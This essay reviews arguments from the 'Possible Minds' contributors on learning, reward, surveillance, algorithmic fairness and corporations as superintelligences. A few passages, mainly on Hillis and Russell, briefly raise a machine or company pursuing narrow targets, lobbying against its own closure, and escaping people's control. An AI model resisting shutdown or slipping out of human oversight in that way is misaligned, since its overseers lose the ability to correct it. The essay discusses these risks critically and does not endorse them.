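Alison Gopnik's chapter, which appeared in Smithsonian magazine as *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, distinguishes two ways to learn. A bottom-up learner finds patterns in many examples, as a spam filter does when it learns from millions of emails that mentions of Nigeria and a million dollars signal spam. A top-down learner starts from an idea of what produces the examples. Gopnik reasoned this way when she received an email inviting her to publish in a journal of clinical biology. It had none of the usual marks of spam, but this one example was enough for her to suspect a trick, because she knew that some journals charge their authors and that her own work was nothing like clinical biology.

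Bottom-up learning needs a lot of data and generalises narrowly, while top-down learning works only if someone first builds in the right ideas. Young children somehow do both. Gopnik's laboratory tests them with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects are on it. After seeing two red blocks start the box and a green-and-yellow pair fail, even eighteen-month-olds work out that the two objects must match, and then choose two objects of the same shape. Children also have ideas that no adult would consider. Gopnik's grandson suggested that an adult who wanted to be a child again should stop eating healthy vegetables, because they make children grow up.

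Gopnik concluded that, until someone solved the "basic paradox of learning", the best AIs would be unable to compete with an average four-year-old. This has proved wrong for results in language, mathematics and programming. Language models can also pick up a new rule from one or two examples, an ability that was supposed to set children apart. Her claim holds up better for the amount of data that learning requires, because a four-year-old has heard tens of millions of words at most and a large language model trains on trillions. One can object that evolution gives the child a head start, so the fair comparison is with a model that has finished its training. That would explain some of the gap, but it also concedes her point that children begin with something useful that engineers don't know how to build.

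She also thought machines needed children's curiosity. She told Cowen (2025), in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, about a video of her small son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs it, turns it over and eats hardly any of it. Gopnik compares this to simulated annealing, a computer science method that starts with wild jumps between possible solutions and gradually shifts to small adjustments. This is a suggestion to engineers about how machines could learn, and it gives no reason to think they can't.

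Gopnik later made a different argument. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compared large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of people know about supply and demand into one number. A language model similarly condenses what people have written and lets others rework it, so someone who asks for help with a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. An intelligent agent, by contrast, acts in a changing world, builds and revises its own models of it, and sets itself new goals. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but thought existing systems were very far from it and that more data and computing power would not turn large models into agents.

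Farrell and colleagues also expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their training data. Proofs of open problems are not in the training data, so the models' recent results in mathematics count against a strong version of this view. Models have also spent a day finding and fixing a fault in a program, which no library catalogue has done. Farrell and colleagues may still be right about what scale alone can achieve, since much of the improvement came from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Their account of where the models' knowledge comes from, and of who profits from it, doesn't depend on how well the models perform. But they were wrong to treat "technology" and "agent" as alternatives, because a corporation is a social technology that also acts as an agent.

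### Deutsch on reward

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for creating explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting them from evidence. Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives, cannot supply the guesses. If the only hypotheses about the hospital's drug are that it helps and that it harms, updating will never add the idea that doctors gave it to the sickest patients.

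Deutsch thought that training by reward makes matters worse. Programmers have improved chess programs since 1948 by increasingly restricting the search to moves that lead towards checkmate. An AGI would have to be free to lose on purpose, play for the most interesting position or invent another game. It would have no fixed output to test for, so Deutsch expected developers to abandon the method of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. As evidence, he cited prehistory, when people with brains like ours invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He blamed cultures that used reward and punishment to stamp out new ideas in children.

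Evolution is the obvious counterexample to Deutsch's claim that training by reward must shut out new ideas. It selected our ancestors by how many descendants they left, and it produced minds that can decide to have no children. Deutsch considers evolving an AGI in a virtual world, but he objects that the experiment would cause vast suffering, which is no reason to think it would fail. If selection by a fixed criterion can produce a creative mind, training by reward might do so too. A reward for correct proofs doesn't specify which ideas a machine should try, and machines have found proofs that no person had thought of. Deutsch could reply that a proof is not always an explanation, but his claim is hard to defend now.

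Deutsch has since put more weight on choosing one's own motivations. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would accept a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If a future model solved quantum gravity and explained why it picked that problem and how it solved it, Deutsch would consider this convincing evidence of general intelligence. Solving a problem set by someone else would meet only part of the test. The rest is hard to check, because a machine might give a good story about its motives that had little to do with what happened inside it.

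### Dyson and Brooks on machines and brains

Pearl disliked deep learning partly because its users could not tell what had gone wrong when it failed. George Dyson thought this was unavoidable. *The Third Law* (Dyson, 2019) proposes a "third law" of AI, that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Dyson pointed out that people can still build things they don't understand, so the law should not reassure anyone who expects AI to wait for a theory of intelligence. He concluded that nobody will ever prove an AI to be good.

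Dyson's law describes deep learning well, but he did not prove it. He supported it with Ashby's Law, which in his version requires a control system to be as complex as whatever it controls. But a thermostat can control the temperature of a house far more complex than itself, because it only needs to respond to temperature changes. Understanding can be partial in the same way. An engineer can follow the learning procedure of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, although nobody can follow all the numbers it learned. Proving something about one kind of behaviour might not require understanding everything else.

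Dyson also expected the next revolution to come from analog computing, which works with continuous quantities. For instance, you can find the middle of a road by stretching a string across it and folding the string in half. Dyson (2015), in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, had already said that no individual deterministic machine would ever think as people do. The leading AI systems of 2026 run on digital chips. Dyson made an exception for networks of deterministic machines, and he counted large digital systems as partly analog if they treat their bits statistically, but these exceptions mean his prediction rules out very little. Deutsch's chapter has a good reply on determinism. An AGI would still be an AGI if you replaced its source of random numbers with a deterministic program that imitates one.

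In "The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor", a conference talk Edge released on 13 May 2019, Rodney Brooks doubted that computation was the right model of the brain. He asked whether decades of ever faster computers had led scientists to see animals as computers too, and whether it was time to revisit the conclusions reached at the Macy Conferences. Deutsch again supplies the best objection, that all thinking is computation and that any general-purpose computer can emulate any other given enough time and memory. But a computer can also simulate a hurricane, and that doesn't mean the hurricane is computing. Even if a computer could imitate a brain perfectly, some other description might explain the brain better.

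AI's recent successes are weak evidence about what intelligence is, much as an aeroplane is weak evidence about how birds fly. They are even weaker evidence about consciousness. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and a machine could not refute that by proving theorems.

In his Edge talk "The Space of Possible Minds", the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan suggested keeping such questions apart by thinking about a space of possible minds. Ball's *The Book of Minds* traces the idea to a computer scientist writing in 1984. The space includes animals, machines, possible aliens and minds that could exist but never will. Shanahan asked how consciousness is distributed through it, and he thought a machine might be highly intelligent without being conscious. If he is right, machines and four-year-olds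 shouldn't be ranked on a single scale, since a machine may be far ahead of a child in some ways and behind in others. But nobody has said how to measure distances in this space, so for now it is only a helpful metaphor.

### Energy and temporary advantages

The geneticist George Church compared the 85,000 watts needed by IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, with the roughly 20 watts a brain needs. Indrė Žliobaitė titled her review of *Possible Minds* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* "AI minds need to think about energy constraints".

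The ratio of 4,250 to 1 compares power and leaves out time. A brain takes years to become good at quizzes. Over twenty years it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which Watson would use in 41 hours. A trained program can also serve many people or run on better hardware later, while each new person has to learn everything from scratch.

Thagard, in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, drew a stronger conclusion, rejecting the view of many philosophers that thinking does not depend on any particular material. He argued that real information processing needs energy, and that the amount depends on the material. This is a good reason to doubt that every material would be practical, but it doesn't show that silicon can't think. In Russell's terms, the power supply is one of the limits of the machine *M*, and a tighter limit may change which program is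 best.

Frank Wilczek expected human advantages of this kind to disappear. In the summary that Brockman printed, he says that artificial intelligence's advantages over natural intelligence "appear permanent", while natural intelligence's advantages, though substantial, "appear transient". Engineers can work on anything that brains do better, but nobody knows how to make neurons as fast as transistors or copy a trained brain. Wilczek gives no date, however, so no surviving human advantage could refute his claim. The human advantage in efficiency may also last longer than most, because efficiency depends on materials as well as programs. Still, Wilczek has been closer to right than the contributors who expected learning machines to stall. Machines have gained on people fastest in mathematics and programming, where they can check their own answers and try again.

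## Who uses the machines, and on whom

A machine can also cause harm by doing exactly what its owner wants. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, adapted from his chapter in *Possible Minds*, Dennett (2019) quotes Norbert Wiener's warning that machines "helpless by themselves" could help "a human being or a block of human beings" to control everyone else. Wiener added that political leaders might exert such control without the machines, through techniques as narrow as anything a machine could devise. A reliable off switch doesn't protect against an owner's misuse of a machine, because the owner may be the one who controls the switch.

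### Cheap computers and valuable clicks

Seth Lloyd calls Wiener's 1950 book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong" in the opening chapter of the pre-publication manuscript, reproduced as Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025). Lloyd agreed with Wiener that automation would displace workers and that democracies could become more authoritarian while fighting authoritarian states, but he considered Wiener's attempts to apply cybernetics to society "an almost unequivocal failure". Wiener thought in terms of control from the top, so he didn't foresee how much innovation would come from the bottom. He also expected the price of a computer to fall only from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, which would have limited ownership to governments and large firms. Cheap computers gave ordinary people far more power, but they also led nearly everyone to carry a tracking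 device.

David Kaiser thought Wiener had also misjudged information. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, measured information by how improbable a message is. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight result carries 3. The measure doesn't depend on meaning. Eight letters picked at random carry about 38 bits, more than eight letters of Shakespeare carry on average, because a reader can partly guess each letter of English text from the ones before it.

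Wiener knew this mathematics, but he kept returning to an older sense of "information", in which it has to tell a community something new and substantial. He thought schoolboys disliked Shakespeare because the lines had become clichés. He also argued that nobody could stockpile information or trade in it like ordinary goods. Kaiser objected that Google, Facebook and Amazon do so very profitably, using clicks and "likes" that mean almost nothing individually.

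Clicks that reveal little individually can together identify a likely buyer. Suppose one user in a thousand is about to buy a pram, and that such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to make each of ten particular clicks. If the clicks are independent, seeing all ten multiplies the odds that a user is about to buy a pram by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising them from 1:999 to slightly better than even. Wiener had taken comfort in thinking that machines could dominate people only once the statistical differences between individuals had vanished. As Kaiser pointed out, the companies that collect this information make their money from those differences. But Wiener was right that information about what people want soon loses its value, so the companies have to keep collecting it.

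### Brooks on software and surveillance

Rodney Brooks thought the situation was "much more pernicious" than Wiener's worst fears, partly because of carelessly written software. Most computers keep data and instructions in the same memory. A program might set aside eight places for a user's name, with instructions in the places just after them. If someone enters twelve characters and the program doesn't check the length, the last four overwrite the instructions. Programmers call this a buffer overrun, and an attacker who chooses those four characters well can make the computer do something its programmer never intended. Brooks blamed a fifty-year race to exploit faster chips, in which software makers abandoned the care that other engineers take for granted. Electricity grids, banks and voting systems now depend on their work. Some programming languages prevent buffer overruns by checking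 lengths automatically, but replacing old software is expensive.

Brooks's other reason was that programs had begun to keep records on their users. Early programs took an input, returned an output and stored nothing. A web browser can fetch a page, record your request, compare it with your earlier ones and send its maker an updated profile of you. Companies can then combine this with your payments, posts and phone location. People agree to this by accepting terms they don't understand, and they give up rights they would never concede to another person face to face. Brooks added that some governments use such methods to suppress dissent.

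Brooks overstates his comparison with Wiener. Wiener feared a new fascism with a machine for governing, and targeted advertising is not worse than that. But Brooks explains a point Wiener missed, that private companies would collect much of what a police state would want to know, simply because it was profitable.

Pinker was much less worried. He took from Wiener the idea that laws, norms and media are channels of feedback that help a society ward off disorder, and he expected open democracies to use them. Selinger (2019), in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, a review of the book, called this optimism "decidedly Pollyannaish". Selinger cited a warning by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union that surveillance was changing from storing recordings to monitoring people automatically as they move about. This matters because human attention used to limit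 surveillance. Watching 1,000 cameras around the clock, with one person per camera, takes 4,200 people working 40 hours a week. Some of them will be lazy, and some may refuse to report a neighbour. A government that uses software instead needs far fewer people to cooperate.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

W. Daniel Hillis thought superintelligence already exists. He told Edge that corporations and nation states are much more powerful than individuals in some ways, though weaker in others. They have goals of their own, which may differ from those of their founders, their owners and the people who keep them running. In his chapter he called them hybrid superintelligences, because they are made of people and machines. He thought they were probably not conscious.

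It may sound mystical to say that a company has a goal that its members don't share, but ordinary voting can produce something similar. Three directors agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable:

| Director | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The outcome depends on the company's voting procedure. If the board votes directly on the launch, it rejects the product by two to one. If it votes separately on safety and profit, both pass by two to one and the launch goes ahead, although most directors oppose it.

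A corporation also resembles the misdirected machine that Stuart Russell described. Managers pursue measurable targets such as quarterly profit, which leave out a lot that people care about, and a company threatened with closure has reason to lobby against it. But a large company may take months to make a decision that software makes in a second, which gives courts, journalists and rivals time to react. Nobody can copy a company overnight, because a second one needs its own trained staff. A company also depends on people who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper.

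The history of corporations and states therefore supports both sides of the argument about AI. People have lived with them for centuries and have often reformed them, which is reassuring. But states have also killed millions of people despite depending on human officials. Hillis's comparison works well as a warning about goals, but is weaker as evidence that people could control a faster machine that didn't need them.

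The economist Glen Weyl makes the same comparison more cheerfully. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that corporations, democracies and religions are superintelligences because they can do things that individuals cannot. One of his examples is Kaizen, the Japanese practice of continual small improvements. Weyl stresses what such organisations let people achieve together, while Hillis asks whether anyone would have chosen the result.

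### Pentland's learning society

Alex Pentland wanted to improve this collective intelligence deliberately. Training a deep network strengthens the connections that helped produce a good result. In his 2017 Edge talk, Pentland proposed treating people as the units of such a network and strengthening the helpful connections between them. In a statement for the Possible Minds Conference, published by Edge, he compared cultural learning to a near-optimal investment strategy. He thought this could make humanity much smarter, and called the result "HumanAI".

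Half of a hypothetical country's clinics use treatment A, which works in 60 per cent of cases, and half use treatment B, which works in 40 per cent. If clinics copy each other in proportion to their successes, A's share after one round is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 60 per cent. It rises to 69 per cent after two rounds and 77 per cent after three, even if nobody knows why A works.

One objection to Pentland's plan is that it seems to need data on everyone. He was enthusiastic that, for the first time, phones and transactions provided "fine-grained data about the behavior of everyone in entire societies". The clinics in the example need to share only their totals, but totals can mislead, as they did in the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to the sickest patients. The network might then copy the wrong treatment. To correct this, the clinics have to record how ill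 each patient was, and perhaps also age, income and address. These details make the learning more reliable but the records more intrusive, and whoever holds the records could also use them to find out who attended a protest.

Someone must also decide what counts as success. A city's network will learn different things if it rewards short commutes than if it rewards clean air. In his chapter, Pentland asks for a culture "with a human feel to it", but a learning network could just as efficiently spread whatever its owner chose to reward. His proposal needs rules about who may see the data and who sets the goal at least as much as it needs good mathematics.

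### Fairness and the wish for objectivity

In "How Should a Society Be?", a talk that Edge published on 1 December 2016, Brian Christian discussed one attempt to make a definition of fairness explicit. Societies value fairness but deliberately leave the word vague, while a programmer has to decide exactly what it means. For example, the programmer must choose whether a fair risk score should wrongly flag the same share of people in every racial group or miss the same share of true cases in each. Christian thought nobody yet knew how to choose, but he saw a "profound opportunity" for citizens to decide what they meant by fairness.

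The difficulty is that reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose a score predicts who will commit another crime. In two groups of 100 people, it is right about 80 per cent of those it flags and misses 20 per cent of the true cases. Half of the first group will reoffend, but only a fifth of the second:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
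| Reoffenders missed | 10 | 4 |
| Other people flagged | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. This isn't a programming error. If *b* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flags that are right and *m* is the share of true cases missed, the false positive rate must be:

*b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − *m*)

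When *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the score is never wrong about those it flags or never finds a true case. The rates can be made equal, but the score then gets worse in another way for one of the groups. Cutting the first group's rate to 5 per cent while keeping 80 per cent of its flags correct would mean missing 80 per cent of its reoffenders. Raising the second group's rate to 20 per cent instead would flag 16 harmless people along with the 16 reoffenders, so half of that group's flags would be wrong. Someone has to choose which error to equalise and who will be harmed as a result.

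The same arithmetic applies to human judges, though they usually don't notice it. The base rates may also be misleading. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will record more repeat offences there even if people in both behave alike.

In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, the historian Peter Galison explains why people hope a score will spare them this choice. He calls someone who distrusts all human judgement an "algorist". Algorists have good evidence that formal methods are accurate. Two Minnesota psychologists reviewed 136 studies and found that these methods did as well as or better than expert judgement in 128 of them. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, led a team that picked the nine most predictive of more than 900 risk factors, to give judges an "objective measure of risk".

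Galison replied that even science has not always valued objectivity in this sense. Eighteenth-century illustrators corrected a skeleton's imperfections to show an ideal skeleton. From about the 1830s, scientists took pride in leaving imperfections in, even a discoloured edge that they knew came from the microscope lens. By the mid-twentieth century they relied on trained judgement again, because experts classified the spectra of stars and read brain recordings better than any fixed procedure could.

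Those last examples are now dated, because learning machines do much of this classification well. Galison's better argument is that accuracy competes with other virtues. After the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford sold physicists an excellent film for recording particle tracks but kept its composition secret, so the physicists could never be fully confident in what they saw. A defendant whose sentence depends on a company's secret algorithm is in a worse position, because the defence cannot check whether the algorithm uses an address as a proxy for race. Christian's public debate about fairness also requires the public to see how the score works.

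Governments have acted on a small part of this. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only a person's profile or an assessment of their personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. The Act permits scores that support a human assessment based on facts about a crime, so the ban leaves out most of the hard cases.

### Dennett's tools and Church's new minds

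Daniel Dennett also wanted legal rules, but his reason was that people would trust AI too much because it seemed human. "We're making tools, not colleagues," he wrote, and he wanted companies to treat humanlike touches as false advertising. He thought operators of powerful systems should have licences and insurance bonds, as pharmacists and crane operators do. To qualify, they would take a kind of reversed Turing test, passing only if they found the system's weaknesses. Makers who "overlook" flaws would face heavy penalties.

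Dennett expected even skilled operators to sometimes give in to the temptation to "befriend" their tools. Companies now sell AI companions for that purpose to people at home. These users will never take a licensing exam, so the market is suited to liability rather than licensing. A California law passed in 2025 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial when a reasonable user might be misled, and lets people harmed by violations sue.

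Dennett thought conscious machines were possible, but that nobody needed them and they would make bad citizens. He once asked students to design a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He argued that a machine with a backup copy has little to fear from prison or dismantling, so its promises aren't credible. But a corporation can't go to prison either, and its contracts are credible because it has money to lose. An AI that had to post a bond could make credible promises for the same reason. Dennett's argument therefore doesn't rule out holding machines legally responsible, though it suggests that responsibility need not involve feelings.

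In an extract published by Long Now, George Church suggested worrying less about "us versus them" and more about the rights of all sentient beings, as biological, robotic and hybrid minds become more varied. He wanted them all to be treated humanely, fairly and safely, and he hoped their diversity would help against dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

The two men could both be right if companies built only unconscious tools and everyone could tell, but neither condition is guaranteed. *AI and Consciousness* describes it as a mainstream view among leading experts that conscious AI has a substantial chance of arriving in the near term, but lists other prominent thinkers who consider it far off or impossible. If a tool were wrongly given rights, such as the right to vote or refuse inspection, its owner could gain extra influence. Denying rights to a conscious being could permit cruelty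 on an enormous scale. Dennett's advice not to build such beings is the safer policy while nobody can tell, but it doesn't cover what to do if someone builds one anyway. Church's principle does, though he leaves open how to recognise a sentient machine.

### Did the book let companies off lightly?

Selinger's main complaint, in a line quoted by Downes.ca, was that the contributors "mostly underplay or quickly move past the supersized consequences of supersized corporate ambitions". He regretted that Brockman had not made political economy a priority and had given the last chapter to Stephen Wolfram, who expects people to follow AIs' advice because it will be good. Selinger asked who would benefit from that advice.

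Several contributors to the book discuss corporate power. Brooks accused companies of hiding behind their platforms to exploit people, Hillis questioned whose interests corporations serve, and Dennett wanted laws to put the "deep pockets" of digital entrepreneurs in escrow for the public good. In the introduction to the manuscript on Epstein Exposed, Brockman describes the dominant companies as holding "the whip that lashes us" and gives their founders' fortunes as $65 billion, $90 billion and $130 billion, but he names no remedy. Brooks considered moral leadership the first and biggest challenge, ahead of legislation. None of the twenty-five contributors was an economist, a lawyer or a political scientist. Selinger was right that few of them had worked out how to limit corporate power, though wrong if he meant that they hadn't noticed it. He suggested experimenting with measures such as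 the bans on facial recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville.

Selinger was less convincing when he borrowed science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's argument that technology billionaires fear a machine that stops at nothing because they behave that way themselves. This may be true of some billionaires, but it doesn't show whether the fear is justified. Selinger also criticised Jaan Tallinn for calling debates about unemployment and bias "stunningly parochial" and for offering no realistic way to limit corporate power. That was a fair criticism of the chapter, though in 2019 Tallinn told an interviewer that governments should prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power.

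By 2026 it was harder to treat corporate ambition and dangerous AI as separate subjects. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reviews a book by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who argues that "a tiny group of people" with enormous resources is trying "to render us obsolete". The reviewer notes that the AI companies have been remarkably open about this ambition. *Jacobin* is a left-wing magazine, but the reviewer also notes that opposition to the companies crosses party lines. If the companies succeed, they will also remove one of the main differences between Hillis's corporations and Russell's machines, because a company that no longer needs most of its staff has fewer people who can refuse its orders.
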